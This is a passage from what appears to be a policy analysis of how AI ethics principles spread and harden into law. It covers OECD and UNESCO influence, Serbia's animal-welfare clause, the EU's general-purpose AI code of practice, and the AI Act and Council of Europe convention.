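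The OECD seems to have been a place for governments to agree on a shared text before some of them legislated, rather than a body instructing the EU. The EU takes part in the OECD's work, and its lawmakers were still negotiating the Act when the OECD committee approved the new wording in October 2023. A definition is also easier to agree on than a principle, because it imposes no duty by itself and companies that sell in several countries benefit when definitions match.

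UNESCO's advice may have influenced the content of Chile's updated AI policy, which the government published in 2024, after UNESCO's assessment. But the advice is unlikely to be the reason Chile updated the policy, because UNESCO wrote it for an update that was already planned.

### New Zealand's strategy

New Zealand signed the OECD's ethical principles for AI six years before it published a national AI strategy. It was the last OECD member to publish one, in July 2025.

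The strategy, *Investing with Confidence*, is mainly about persuading businesses to use AI. The government decided against a dedicated AI law and relies on existing ones, such as its privacy and consumer protection laws. For ethics, it uses the OECD principles instead of writing its own. This is very clear evidence of the OECD's influence, because the source does not have to be inferred from similar wording. The government's reasons are less clear. A small trading country has commercial reasons to match its partners, which would fit the competition mechanism, but using principles it had already signed was also less work.

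When the OECD revises its list of principles, governments that refer to it adopt the additions without drafting anything. The clauses on misinformation could reach New Zealand's policy in this way. But a government that relies on the common list has little reason to add commitments of its own. New Zealand had done so before, in its 2020 Algorithm Charter, which commits the government agencies that sign it to include a Māori perspective in how they develop and use algorithms. The OECD principles contain nothing equivalent, so this commitment depends on a separate document that most foreign drafters will never read.

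### Regional texts

Regional bodies are another source of common wording. African strategies match the African Union's text more closely than EU members' strategies match the EU's. Faveri and Bhasin found only two goals in the African national strategies that were missing from the continental one. In Europe, member states mention human rights and national security as goals more often than the European Commission does. The strategy for the Nordic and Baltic countries shares only five goals with its members' strategies, and Faveri and Bhasin think it works more as a statement of values than as a plan.

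Faveri and Bhasin suggest that African governments draw on the regional text. This is plausible for Kenya, whose 2025 strategy came out after the African Union adopted its own in 2024, but it can't apply to Egypt's first strategy, from 2021. Timing is an even bigger problem for their European comparison, which treats a 2025 Commission plan as the EU's current regional strategy. Many member states published their strategies between 2018 and 2021, so they could not have copied it.

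A national strategy is also unlikely to contain a goal that is missing from a long regional text covering growth, education, research, data protection and ethics, whether or not its drafters read that text. The EU exerts its influence mostly through legislation, and a member state doesn't need to repeat the AI Act in its strategy because the Act applies there anyway. The finding is therefore better evidence of how African and European governments write strategies than of which regional body has more power.

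In 2024, the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) published a guide to AI governance and ethics with seven principles, including transparency, fairness and human-centricity. The guide is voluntary and mainly addresses companies, so it isn't a regional strategy, and Faveri and Bhasin did not include it. The OECD blog post *From dialogue to delivery* describes governments in the region as still setting up the governance they need for emerging risks.

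### Do too many declarations devalue one another?

The philosopher Luciano Floridi argues in *Normative Inflation and the Crying Wolf Effect* (2026) that publishing so many AI principles does harm. He compares it to printing money. If a central bank issues more currency while the economy produces no more goods, each note buys less. Likewise, if governments keep issuing AI principles without becoming better able to enforce them, each new declaration influences behaviour less. The first may set an agenda and the second may reinforce it, but by the tenth or twentieth, people have learned to expect no consequences.

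Floridi does not object to soft law as such. He distinguishes "iterative" soft law, which leads towards binding rules, from "substitutive" soft law, which takes their place. He suggests four signs that a text is iterative:

- It has an expiry date or a review mechanism.
- It is explicitly a step towards a binding instrument, with a timetable.
- It gives specific responsibilities to identifiable actors.
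- It includes some monitoring or reporting.

Floridi thinks a text with none of these is almost certainly substitutive. He puts UNESCO's Recommendation and the recent AI summit declarations in this category, and regards the OECD principles as the one partial exception. He considers substitutive texts worse than nothing, because they use up campaigners' time and let politicians answer calls for regulation by saying that work is in progress.

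Parts of this argument are convincing. Schwab and colleagues found that states have put few of their rules on general-purpose AI into binding law, and governments report difficulty applying the OECD principles, as Floridi would expect. Signing places almost no burden on a government, so it has little reason to refuse or to change.

However, Floridi's classification of the two main texts is shaky. He writes that UNESCO's Recommendation has no monitoring mechanism, but UNESCO's announcement of the adoption (2021) includes a commitment to ask states to report regularly on their progress, and the readiness assessments are a gentle form of monitoring. The OECD principles clearly show only two of his four signs, review and monitoring. They contain no timetable for a binding agreement, and they assign duties to broad groups such as "AI actors". The two texts therefore differ little on his own test.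 The OECD's text stood out because the EU was working on a law at the time and needed a definition. Floridi partly concedes this when he attributes the OECD's success to its institutional setting.

His examples of harm are also weak. He cites Australia's Robodebt scheme, which unlawfully demanded money from welfare recipients, and SyRI, a Dutch system for detecting welfare fraud that a court struck down in 2020, and notes that both countries had adopted AI principles. But Robodebt started by 2016 and the legal basis for SyRI dates from 2014, years before either government adopted its principles. The harms continued for a while after that, but the schemes can't have begun because the principles created a false sense of security.

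Floridi says he would be wrong if successive declarations had made binding agreements more likely. Some history suggests they can. The OECD's 1980 privacy guidelines were not binding, yet they underlie many later privacy laws in the United States, Europe and Asia, according to CR International's *OECD Principles on Artificial Intelligence adopted & inspirational for G20*. That influence took decades to develop, and the OECD's AI principles are only seven years old. Floridi replies that AI develops too fast for such a slow process, and that European data protection had a strong regulator and a well-defined subject, both of which AI lacks internationally.

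Counting texts can't show whether declarations make binding rules more or less likely. The AI Act and the Council of Europe's convention both followed a large number of declarations, but the EU might have legislated without them. A fair test would use the event-history model described earlier to estimate whether each additional declaration a country joins raises or lowers its yearly chance of passing a binding rule. Floridi offers no such estimate. His evidence comes mostly from research on people who stop reacting to repeated warnings and from the failure of self-regulation in the technology industry. Until someone runs the test, "normative inflation" is a reasonable hypothesis about texts that nobody follows up, but a much less persuasive description of the OECD's and UNESCO's work.

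### Resolution 63/15 and the Dumfries House Principles

Floridi's argument can be used to make predictions about two texts from late 2026. On 6 October the UN Human Rights Council, a body of 47 states, adopted Resolution 63/15 on AI and human rights without a vote. Yuval Shany, a legal scholar, summarises it in the Institute for Ethics in AI's *Towards a global AI human rights law*. The Council had adopted resolutions on new digital technologies in 2019, 2021, 2023 and 2025, but this is its first detailed one on AI alone. Thirteen states sponsored the resolution, which calls for human rights impact assessments, meaningful human oversight and effective remedies, and cites UNESCO's Recommendation.

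By its fifth resolution, the Council had moved from technology in general to particular rights that AI can affect, such as privacy and non-discrimination, which suggests that declarations don't simply lose value as they accumulate. The resolution also differs from most lists of AI principles because it refers to treaties that already bind the states that have ratified them. A court or a UN committee could use it to decide what the existing right to privacy requires of an AI system. None of Floridi's four signs covers this way of gaining legal force.

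The demands on governments are nevertheless loose. The resolution calls on them to consider human rights when they write their own rules and to take "appropriate measures", allowing for national circumstances. Shany welcomes it but thinks it falls short in several ways. In Faveri and Bhasin's sample, 31% of national strategies made human rights a goal, so one way to measure the resolution's influence will be to see whether the share is higher among new strategies.

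The Dumfries House Principles fit Floridi's description much better. King Charles presented them at Buckingham Palace on 4 December, after a meeting with technology executives at Dumfries House in Scotland in September. The Straits Times' *King Charles and tech giants set out principles for human-centred AI* (2026) lists Nvidia, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic among the companies that helped to develop them. Some of the ten principles are familiar, such as the one that AI should be safe, honest and transparent by design. Another, that AI is an essential engine of human progress, requires no action from anyone. The Ditchley Foundation, which helped to run the discussions, says they are not meant to prescribe a system of regulation.

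No government adopted these principles, so they don't add to the number of states that accept any norm. They could still either delay or encourage regulation in Britain. The prime minister, Andy Burnham, attended the launch days after warning that AI's capabilities could outrun human control. If ministers start citing the principles as a reason not to legislate, that would support Floridi's claim that declarations displace regulation. If a bill instead turns the line about human responsibility for the gravest decisions into a duty on a named company or official, the principles will have been a step towards binding law.

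## What has become of Serbia's clause on animal welfare?

More than three and a half years after Serbia adopted its ethics guidelines, no other national government appears to have written a similar clause on animals into an AI strategy or guideline. The closest thing to a second adoption is a phrase about "non-human welfare" in the EU's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI. That phrase probably draws more on an older European text than on Serbia's.

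### What the clause asks for

In the guidelines, the Serbian government states that AI systems "must be in harmony with the wellbeing of humans, animals and the environment". The glossary gives a reason for including animals, defining ethics as the study of human behaviour that affects other people, ecosystems and "animals that may feel pain, suffering, fear and stress".

The glossary is more unusual than the clause. Policy texts often treat animals as part of the environment, which protects species and habitats but not individual animals. If an AI-controlled trap kills a fox slowly, an environmental principle gives little reason to object as long as foxes are plentiful, whereas a principle based on pain and fear applies to each animal. But the glossary's definition places no duty on anybody, so any duty has to come from the clause.

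Serbia's guidelines are not binding, despite the word "must". Universidad de los Andes' *Ethical Guidelines for Development, Implementation and Use*, an entry in a Colombian catalogue of AI policies, lists them as in force but not mandatory. CMS's *AI laws and regulation in Serbia*, a law firm's guide, also calls them non-binding. Public authorities, companies and individuals are supposed to follow them, but no authority checks whether they do.

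"Harmony" is also too vague to settle a real case. Suppose a company sells software that detects sick chickens from the sound of their coughing. The farmer can treat the birds earlier, which is good for them, but can also keep more birds in the same shed without losing them to disease. The company could claim to be in harmony with the chickens' wellbeing whichever the farmer does.

The more detailed parts of the guidelines do little for animal welfare. The "do not harm" principle, as Schönherr summarises it, requires AI systems to avoid damage to people and their property. A farm animal fits into that principle most easily as the farmer's property. Of the seven conditions for reliable AI, "social and environmental well-being" is the closest to animal welfare.

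### Where the wording came from

According to the Serbian firm Zunic Law, the government wrote the guidelines to carry out its first AI strategy, which made ethical and safe use of AI one of five goals. Schönherr reports that the guidelines rely largely on UNESCO's Recommendation, which Serbian representatives helped create, and presents them as a step towards aligning Serbia's rules with the EU's.

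The structure shows clear European influence. The EU expert group's 2019 guidelines set seven requirements: human agency and oversight, technical robustness and safety, privacy and data governance, transparency, diversity and fairness, societal and environmental well-being, and accountability. Serbia's seven conditions cover the same subjects in the same order, which is unlikely to have happened independently. Both documents also include a self-assessment questionnaire.

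The reference to animals could have come from UNESCO's preamble, which names animal welfare as something AI can affect, or from the EU's questionnaire, which asks developers about risks to animals. The glossary's sentence on pain and fear seems to be Serbia's own addition. Neither the Serbian government's notice of adoption nor the newsletter from the law firm Schönherr mentions animals. Schönherr was writing for clients who might have to change their products, and evidently didn't think the clause worth reporting.

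### Was Serbia first?

Several earlier texts mention animals, but none of them is a national government's policy.

| Year | Text | Who issued it | What it contains on animals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Montréal Declaration | Université de Montréal | The first of ten principles: AI must permit the growth of the well-being of "all sentient beings" |
| 2018 | Draft ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI | EU expert group | The principle of doing no harm may extend to "the environment and animals" |
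| 2019 | Final version of the same guidelines | EU expert group | The principle refers to "all living beings"; animals appear by name only in a checklist |
| 2021 | Recommendation on the Ethics of AI | UNESCO's 193 members | The preamble names animal welfare among the things AI can affect |
| 2023 | Ethics guidelines | Government of Serbia | AI systems must be in harmony with the wellbeing of animals |
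| 2025 | Code of practice for general-purpose AI | Experts appointed by the European Commission | "Non-human welfare" is an example of a risk |

The Montréal Declaration is the strongest of the early texts because it puts sentient beings in its leading principle. It adds that people may pursue their preferences with AI only if they don't harm other sentient beings. The engineering body IEEE took a more common approach in *Ethically Aligned Design*, which Coghlan and colleagues note mentions consequences for animals in its introductory material but not in its principles.

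The EU's wording on animals became weaker over time. Its expert group named animals under a main principle in the 2018 draft. In the final text, the group changed "animals" in that principle to "all living beings" and kept only a question about the "potential impact or safety risk to the environment or to animals". The EU later made environmental protection one of the AI Act's objectives but left animals out.

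Even so, campaigners found the 2019 text useful. *Human rights bias* (Rowley, 2020), an article for the Vegan Society, treated it as stating a duty to consider animals when developing AI. This was a generous reading, since the text only posed a question in a voluntary checklist, but advocates were already citing an official text on AI and animals three years before Serbia published one.

Serbia's claim to be first holds if "first" means the first national government to make animals' wellbeing a requirement for AI systems in general. Every UNESCO member, including Serbia, had already accepted in 2021 that AI can affect animal welfare, though this imposed no duty. Haidar's study of national declarations also lists the Montréal Declaration as Canada's entry, so a researcher relying on that dataset would credit Canada with the first national commitment.

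### Attention without adoption

The philosopher Peter Singer, author of *Animal Liberation*, and the researcher Tse Yip Fai publicised the Serbian text soon after it appeared. In *Including animals in ethics applied to AI*, a 2023 presentation for the International Telecommunication Union (the UN's agency for communications technology), they quoted the Serbian glossary as evidence that a government already agreed with them.

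They also reported that, of the 72 AI ethics principles or statements they reviewed, only Serbia's discussed animals. None of the 77 university courses on AI or computer ethics did, and at most seven of the more than 200 papers and books did. The welfare of conscious machines, which are so far hypothetical, came up far more often.

The count of one in 72 depends on what qualifies as discussing animals. Accepting a reference to "all sentient beings" or a question in a checklist would add the Montréal and EU texts, which Coghlan and colleagues treat as giving animals some prominence. A looser count would still include only a handful of documents among hundreds.

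Singer and Tse's presentation publicized the clause, but it's hard to find a government that responded. Researchers have often missed it. Coghlan and colleagues published the fullest argument for such clauses in January 2026. Their survey covers documents from the EU, UNESCO, the OECD, Australia and Montréal, but the paper's main text doesn't mention Serbia.

New Zealand is a better test than most countries of whether a government would take up the idea without being asked by an international body. Farming is central to its economy, and its 2025 strategy identifies agriculture as a key sector for AI but contains nothing on animal welfare. *AI and Animal Welfare*, an article by the policy president of New Zealand's Animal Justice Party, reports that AI-powered virtual fencing, in which collars keep cattle within boundaries set on an app, is already used on hundreds of thousands of animals.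 The national advisory committee on animal welfare recommended safeguards in about 2021, and campaigners petitioned for a parliamentary inquiry in 2024. In 2025 the government replied that this was "not a key area for reconsideration".

The New Zealand government had heard the argument about one AI product and decided not to act, so it didn't simply overlook the issue. The process may also have favoured industry. According to the same article, the interviews for a ministry report on AI in food production were only with industry representatives, and the report concluded that stakeholders cared mainly about economic outcomes. The Animal Welfare Act 1999 still protects New Zealand's cattle, but it has no provisions specific to AI. The article also describes a search of other countries' AI frameworks, which found references to animals only in Serbia's.

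### "Non-human welfare" in the EU's code

The European Commission published its code of practice for general-purpose AI in July 2025. Its chapter on systemic risks, which are large-scale dangers from the most advanced models, mentions "non-human welfare". Coghlan and colleagues attribute the phrase to people who argued during the drafting that these risks should include risks to animals. Moret says in *Other Projects* that he contributed to the efforts that got the phrase included.

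This was norm entrepreneurship in Finnemore and Sikkink's sense, but Serbia's clause doesn't seem to have been the model. Coghlan and colleagues report that advocates supported the new wording by citing the EU's own 2019 guidelines, which the Commission had requested. This was sensible, since officials in Brussels had much more reason to respect those guidelines than one from a country trying to join the EU.

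Whether the code actually requires anybody to assess risks to animals depends on how a company identifies its risks. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* is voluntary, though companies can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. The experts who led the drafting assumed that only about five to 15 companies would be subject to the duties it covers. A company that signs agrees to assess each model in four steps:

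1. Identify the systemic risks that come from the model.
2. Analyse each one.
3. Decide whether the risks are acceptable.
4. If they aren't, add safeguards and assess the model again.

The code names four systemic risks, which the law firm Gilbert + Tobin lists as help with making weapons of mass destruction, cyber attacks, the manipulation of people's behaviour and opinions, and people losing control of AI. Non-human welfare appears only as an example of the other risks that companies should consider at the first step. A company has to analyse it further only if it concludes that its model poses a systemic risk of that kind.

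A signatory could easily consider the risk to animals briefly, decide that it isn't systemic and go no further. When in doubt, signatories interpret the types of risk using the AI Act's definition of systemic risk, which mentions public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole, but not animals. The lead drafters also urged the Commission to state that the duties cover only risks specific to the most advanced capabilities. Software doesn't need to be that advanced to help a farmer confine pigs more closely.

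The code does give campaigners grounds to question companies about animal welfare. Signatories recognise the importance of consulting civil society and of taking precautions where scientific evidence is incomplete. An animal welfare group could ask a signatory how it considered non-human welfare, and it would reflect poorly on the company if it had not.

*A governance window for AI welfare in the EU AI Act*, written for a campaign by The Harder Problem Fund, notes that nobody has worked out what the phrase means in practice. The campaign is concerned with the possibility of conscious AI, and it lists the phrase as a possible way to get that subject into European policy. "Non-human" can be read to cover machines as well as animals, but Serbia's wording can't. The broader reading could bring in new allies, but it could also make the clause more controversial. Idaho and Utah have already passed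 laws that deny legal personhood to both animals and AI.

### What an assessment could look like

In *Your AI Travel Agent Would Book You a Bullfight*, Brazilek, Christoph and colleagues (2026) tried to measure the risk. Some of them work for Sentient Futures, an organisation that campaigns on AI and animals. They had ten AI models act as travel agents, with tools to search for experiences and buy tickets. The imaginary customer asked for something exciting in a particular city and didn't mention animals. Each of the 13 scenarios offered six to eight options, including at least one that exploited animals, such as a bullfight in Seville, and at least one that didn't.

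An agent that picked at random would have avoided the harmful options 65% of the time. The best model, Claude Opus 4.8, avoided them 64.7% of the time, and the two worst did so 19% of the time. When the agent was told that it worked for a travel company that values "the people, animals, and places" a trip touches, scores rose by 17 to 77 percentage points.

Brazilek and colleagues present the test as a practical way for companies to measure a risk named in the code. It would be a useful start, because a company could run it on a new model and publish the score. But 65% isn't a fair benchmark for indifference to animals, because the researchers deliberately made the harmful option the closest match to the customer's request. An agent that only tried to find what the customer wanted would score below chance. The researchers acknowledge this and plan to compare the models with human travel agents.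 The large improvement under the second set of instructions is more informative, since it shows that companies using the models can easily change the result.

The scores also varied greatly between activities. The models avoided a swim with captive dolphins in Hawaii 83% of the time, but they almost always booked a marine park in Orlando. They were more likely to avoid an activity when animal welfare made up a larger share of public discussion about it. If this pattern holds in other settings, AI agents will mostly reproduce existing attitudes, and a policy that requires "harmony" with animals' wellbeing would need to specify which practices it covers.

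Brazilek and colleagues say the code doesn't require any specific test. They also say it identifies non-human welfare as a systemic risk, which makes the code sound stronger than it is.

### The clause in Serbia since 2023

Serbia's guidelines belong to an earlier AI policy, and the government adopted a new AI strategy for 2025–2030 at the beginning of 2025. CMS lists the guidelines alongside both the old and new strategies, so the government hasn't abandoned them. Even if the new strategy leaves out animals, that wouldn't repeal the clause.

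It's unclear whether the new strategy repeats the commitment to animals, or whether the AI law that Serbia has been preparing will. The law matters much more. Milenkovic and colleagues describe the guidelines as a supplement to the strategy, and Popovic writes in *AI Legislative Guide* that Serbia has no specific AI legislation or formal regulatory guidance. While everything is voluntary, the clause on animals has the same legal force as the guidelines' principles on privacy or fairness. If parliament makes those principles binding but not the one on animals, companies will be able to safely ignore the clause.

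Serbia's wish to join the EU makes that outcome more likely. A Serbian law designed to match the AI Act will include no duty towards animals, because the Act has none. To keep the clause, Serbian lawmakers would have to add something the EU doesn't require, at some cost to companies that want a single set of rules.

### Five objections to including animals

Coghlan and colleagues defend clauses of this kind against five objections. Their replies vary a good deal in strength.

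AI affects animals in many ways, which convincingly answers the objection that it doesn't affect them much. Farmers use AI to feed animals, monitor their health and estimate their growth. Conservation agencies use traps that identify a species and deliver poison, which may kill the wrong animal. Poachers can use the same image recognition that helps rangers protect wildlife. AI can also help animals, for example by replacing experiments on them or improving veterinary diagnosis.

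Singer and Tse also discuss self-driving cars. By one estimate, cars kill between 89 million and 340 million birds a year in the United States, and Singer and Tse say that the vehicles' software identifies few animals other than cats, dogs and large species. They expect AI in farming to have the same effect as antibiotics, which kept crowded birds alive and so allowed farmers to crowd them further. The economic logic of this forecast is sound, since a farm that can detect disease sooner can keep its animals closer together.

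Another objection is that people have no duties to animals. Coghlan and colleagues reply that animals can suffer, and that this matters in itself. They compare torturing a dog with smashing a computer, which wrongs only the computer's owner. They answer the view that only rational beings count by pointing out that some people with severe mental impairments aren't rational either, and nobody concludes that those people don't matter. They also argue that people owe more to animals that depend on them, such as pets and livestock, and that treating animals well often benefits people.

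Governments rarely need to settle this philosophical dispute, because most have already passed laws against cruelty to animals. The EU's founding treaties go further and require the Union and its members to give "full regard" to the welfare of animals as sentient beings in areas that include farming, research and technological development. A government with such laws can't consistently argue that it has no duty to animals once AI is involved, only that its existing laws are enough.

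The third objection is that, although animals matter, duties to people nearly always come first. Coghlan and colleagues draw on the philosopher Mary Midgley, who rejected the idea that compassion is scarce and must be rationed. They note that early campaigners for animals also campaigned for women and children. They add that the interests of people and animals often coincide, because crowded farms increase the risk of new diseases and worsen climate change.

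This reply is persuasive for easy measures, such as training a car to recognise more species, but less so where interests conflict. New Zealand kills millions of possums, stoats and other introduced animals to protect native birds, and more accurate machines could reduce both the suffering and the number of birds lost, or just make the killing faster. Cheap meat also conflicts with animal welfare. Coghlan and colleagues don't claim that animals have the same moral standing as people, so their argument shows that animals deserve some weight but not how much. That is enough to justify mentioning animals in a guideline, but whoever applies the guideline still has to make the hard decisions.

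The fourth objection is that people disagree far more over how to treat animals than over how to treat each other, so perhaps a public body should stay out of the argument. Coghlan and colleagues answer that a minority view can be correct and that respecting different opinions doesn't require silence when somebody may suffer serious harm. This is a good ethical argument, but it gives little help to an official who has to get a text past an agriculture ministry that disagrees.

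Coghlan and colleagues' practical answer is better. An organisation can choose a more moderate commitment than the one it thinks is right, if more people will support it. They also note that public support for protecting animals is growing. But drafters often make a text moderate by making it vague, and Coghlan and colleagues warn that unclear mentions could undermine protection. "Harmony" is acceptable to both a chicken farmer and an animal rights activist because each can read it differently. A narrower commitment, such as testing whether an automated trap kills only the species it is meant to kill, might attract as much support, and developers would know what to do.

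The final objection is that ethics guidelines are useless or even harmful, because companies and governments can hide behind them. Coghlan and colleagues concede much of this. They cite an experiment where reading ethics guidance made no immediate difference to how engineers and students answered ethical questions, and they expect that many companies, perhaps most, will take animals seriously only when the law requires it. Their main reply is that animals are so overlooked in discussions of AI that even a weak mention is worth having. They add that people can use public commitments against those who make them. Google employees who opposed Project Maven, a military AI programme, cited the company's own pledges and at first succeeded.

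Serbia's clause offers little support for this reply. It has been in force since 2023, and nobody appears to have used it to challenge a farm, a carmaker or a ministry. Google's employees could speak for themselves, and the company needed to keep them, but animals need someone to complain for them, and Serbia's guidelines don't give anybody that role. Coghlan and colleagues propose creating bodies to represent animals' interests, modelled partly on the ethics committees that review animal experiments.

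The EU's experience supports the reply better. Advocates could cite the 2019 guidelines when they asked for a reference to animals in the code, so a line in a checklist helped to produce a line in a more important document six years later. Coghlan and colleagues also credit the guidelines with helping to get environmental protection into the AI Act. But the guidelines mentioned animals too, and the Act left them out, so a mention is far from enough.

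The charge of ethics washing is also weaker here than in the debate about AI regulation generally. Floridi worries that declarations displace binding rules, but no government was close to passing a law on AI and animals when Serbia adopted its guidelines, so the clause had nothing to displace. The clause may have achieved very little, but it's hard to see what harm it has done.

### Still at the emergence stage

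The commitment to animals is in emergence, the first stage of the norm life cycle. It has dedicated campaigners, several sympathetic texts and the support of one government, but it lacks most of the conditions that helped other norms spread.

Unlike those who campaigned against landmines, the animal welfare campaigners don't yet have a single clear demand. They have asked for recognition of sentience, wider risk assessments, cars that detect animals better, rules for farms and limits on communicating with whales. These may all be reasonable, but a minister persuaded that animals matter still wouldn't know which one to adopt.

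The norm also lacks a government that promotes it abroad. Academics and campaigners cite Serbia's clause, but there is little sign of Serbian officials urging other countries to copy it. Most governments don't look to Serbia as an example anyway. Its guidelines follow the EU's structure, and neighbours that also want to join the EU have the same reason to copy Brussels directly. Adoption by Germany, the Netherlands or a major farming country such as Brazil would have more influence. For AI in farming, the largest producers matter most, including China, where one company has built a 26-storey pig farm. Their governments would face the most resistance from their own industries.

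Campaigners could make more use of laws against cruelty, which already forbid some ways of treating animals, whatever tools people use. A clause that applied those laws to automated systems would need no new agreement about animals' moral status, and would be easier to defend than "harmony". In Europe, campaigners can also cite the treaty's requirement to consider animal welfare in technology policy, but the AI Act shows that lawmakers can overlook it when nobody presses them.

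International organisations could also spread the commitment without persuading each government separately. If a revision of the OECD principles mentioned animals, for example, New Zealand's policy would cover them without redrafting. But every OECD member would have to accept the change, and several have large livestock industries. The EU's code may be easier to change. The experts who led the drafting of its safety chapter recommended regular reviews, such as every two years, which would put the first in 2027. Campaigners could then ask the Commission to define non-human welfare or specify a test for it, so that a company could no longer satisfy the code just by mentioning animals.

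## By what routes does a soft clause become binding?

Serbia's clause on animals has no more legal force today than it had in 2023, but other soft principles have gained more force. The most thorough route is codification, in which a legislature writes a principle into a statute. Governments can also put the principle into a treaty, pass a law that refers to a voluntary code, or make compliance a condition of a contract or a professional licence. Some governments pressure companies to follow a text that remains voluntary on paper. The routes differ in how many people they reach, how precise the duty becomes, and how easily a later government can undo it.

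### From the 2019 guidelines to the AI Act

The EU provides the best-documented case of codification. In April 2019, its expert group published guidelines that set out seven requirements for trustworthy AI. When the European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, it stated in the explanatory memorandum that the requirements for high-risk AI derived from those guidelines, which more than 350 organisations had piloted. The Act entered into force in August 2024. The systems it classes as high-risk include those that employers use to sort job applications and banks use to assess borrowers.

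| Requirement in the 2019 guidelines | What the AI Act contains | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | Providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee and stop them (Article 14), and organisations using them must assign competent people to do so (Article 26) | Duty with fines |
| Technical robustness and safety | Risk management (Article 9); accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity (Article 15) | Duty with fines |
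| Privacy and data governance | Quality standards for training and test data (Article 10); privacy itself stays mainly with the EU's data protection regulation | Duty with fines |
| Transparency | Automatic logs (Article 12), instructions for the organisations using a system (Article 13), notices to the public (Article 50) | Duty with fines |
| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Checks for bias in data (Article 10) and accessibility for disabled people (Article 16); diverse development teams and consultation appear only among the voluntary codes (Article 95) | Partly a duty |
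| Societal and environmental well-being | Voluntary codes on environmental sustainability (Article 95); developers of general-purpose models must document their energy use (Article 53) | Largely voluntary |
| Accountability | Technical documentation (Article 11), quality management (Article 17), checks before sale (Article 43), reports of serious incidents (Article 73) | Duty with fines |

Most of these duties apply only to high-risk systems. A company that breaches them can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, the same maximum as for Article 50. The EU has postponed the high-risk duties, so companies don't yet face those fines.

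To make human oversight enforceable, legislators had to decide who owes the duty and what would count as meeting it. The guidelines offered several models, from a person who approves each decision to one who only supervises the system as a whole. Article 14 instead requires that the person in charge be able to understand the system's limits, guard against trusting it automatically, disregard its output, and stop it. For most systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other bodily features, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. The principle also narrowed, from all AI in the guidelines to only high-risk systems in Article 14.

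Environmental well-being had the same rank as human oversight in 2019, but little of it became a legal duty. Article 95 tells the Commission's AI Office and the member states to encourage voluntary codes, which may cover reducing AI's effect on the environment. The Commission must also ask the EU's standards bodies for documents on saving energy and other resources. Developers of general-purpose models have the firmest duty. They must record how much energy a model consumed, or an estimate, and give the figure to the authorities on request, but they don't have to reduce it.

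The legislative record partly explains the difference. In a February 2020 white paper, the Commission reported feedback from organisations that had tried out the guidelines. Existing law already reflected several of the seven requirements, but in many sectors it did not specifically cover transparency, traceability and human oversight. The white paper then proposed requirements for high-risk AI on training data, record-keeping, information, robustness and human oversight, but no comparable requirement on the environment. The 2021 proposal left both environmental sustainability and the diversity of development teams to voluntary codes.

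The European Parliament tried to change this. Its June 2023 position would have applied a set of general principles, including social and environmental well-being, to every AI system. High-risk systems would have had to log their energy consumption, and developers of the largest models would have had to reduce theirs. The member states' governments had not proposed these duties, and the December 2023 compromise kept only the weaker ones. The Parliament and the governments negotiated largely in private, so the published texts show what they dropped but not all their reasons.

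The Act's design is probably one reason it left out an environmental duty. It follows EU product safety law, under which a manufacturer shows before sale that its product meets certain requirements. An inspector can check whether a recruitment tool has a way to override its ranking. But the tool's environmental effect depends on how many people use it and how the data centre gets its electricity, and neither is a property of the product. EU energy efficiency law also already required large data centres to report their consumption. The Parliament's amendments show that a duty was possible, but the Act's design and the existing law made it easier to leave out.

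The principles that didn't become duties still appear in the Act. Recital 27, part of its introductory text, lists all seven principles and recommends them as a basis for voluntary codes, but it leaves out the guidelines' mention of animals. A recital can help a court interpret an article, but it imposes no duties of its own.

### A treaty that is not yet in force

A treaty can turn a principle into an obligation for many states at once. The Council of Europe opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024 and counted 21 signatories when Albania signed in June 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026). In October, the Dutch government's treaty database still listed 21, of which only the EU had ratified (*Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*). The EU ratified on 15 May, after the European Parliament had consented by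 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions (European Interest, *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

The convention enters into force about three months after its fifth ratification, provided at least three of the five are from Council of Europe member states. The EU has ratified but is not a member state, so four more parties must ratify, including at least three member states. No EU country has signed separately, so those three will probably come from the 15 non-EU member states that have signed, such as Norway, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. Serbia is a member state but has not signed.

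The convention's principles, which include human dignity, transparency, accountability, equality, privacy and reliability, would be familiar to anyone who had read a national AI strategy. A party must adopt measures to uphold them when its public authorities, or companies acting for them, use AI. It must also give people a way to complain about AI systems that significantly affect their human rights, and have a process for assessing risks. The convention does not cover national defence, and parties may exempt activities that protect national security.

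Each party can apply the convention's principles directly to other companies or address the risks those companies create through "other appropriate measures". The treaty database reproduces three declarations on this choice: Norway will apply the principles to companies, Ukraine has chosen other measures, and the EU will rely on the AI Act. The treaty could therefore impose quite different duties on companies in Norway and Ukraine.

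The convention scores high on obligation but low on precision and delegation, the three dimensions Abbott and colleagues use to assess legal rules. Parties must report to a conference of all the parties, which can make recommendations, but the convention creates no court and leaves disputes to negotiation. Schwab and colleagues add that eight jurisdictions in their sample negotiated or signed the convention, and none took on a duty aimed at general-purpose AI by doing so.

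The EU reversed the usual order by adopting its statute before ratifying the treaty, and it will carry out the treaty mainly through that statute. The treaty's main effect there may be to make the statute's protections harder to repeal, since repealing them could force the EU to breach the treaty or withdraw from it. Ratification could do more in a signatory without an AI law, such as Albania, because the government would have to decide which existing rules satisfy the treaty's principles and write new ones where none do.

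### What signing the EU's code changes

Legislators can keep a statute short and let a voluntary code supply the detail. The AI Act does this for general-purpose models. Developers of the most capable ones, those with "systemic risk", must evaluate their models, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The Act includes relatively little about how to do this, and the 2025 code of practice fills in much of the detail. For example, Schwab and colleagues point out that the Act requires reports of serious incidents "without undue delay", whereas the code sets a staged schedule.

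Signing this code, like signing the code on AI-generated content, changes how a company proves that it has met its duties but leaves the duties unchanged. Suppose the AI Office asks two developers, only one of which has signed, to show that they tested a model adequately. The signatory can show that it carried out the tests described in the code. The other developer has to describe its own method and persuade the AI Office that it is good enough. If either fails, it has broken the Act rather than the code, and can be fined for that. The Commission must also take commitments under the code into account when it sets a fine.

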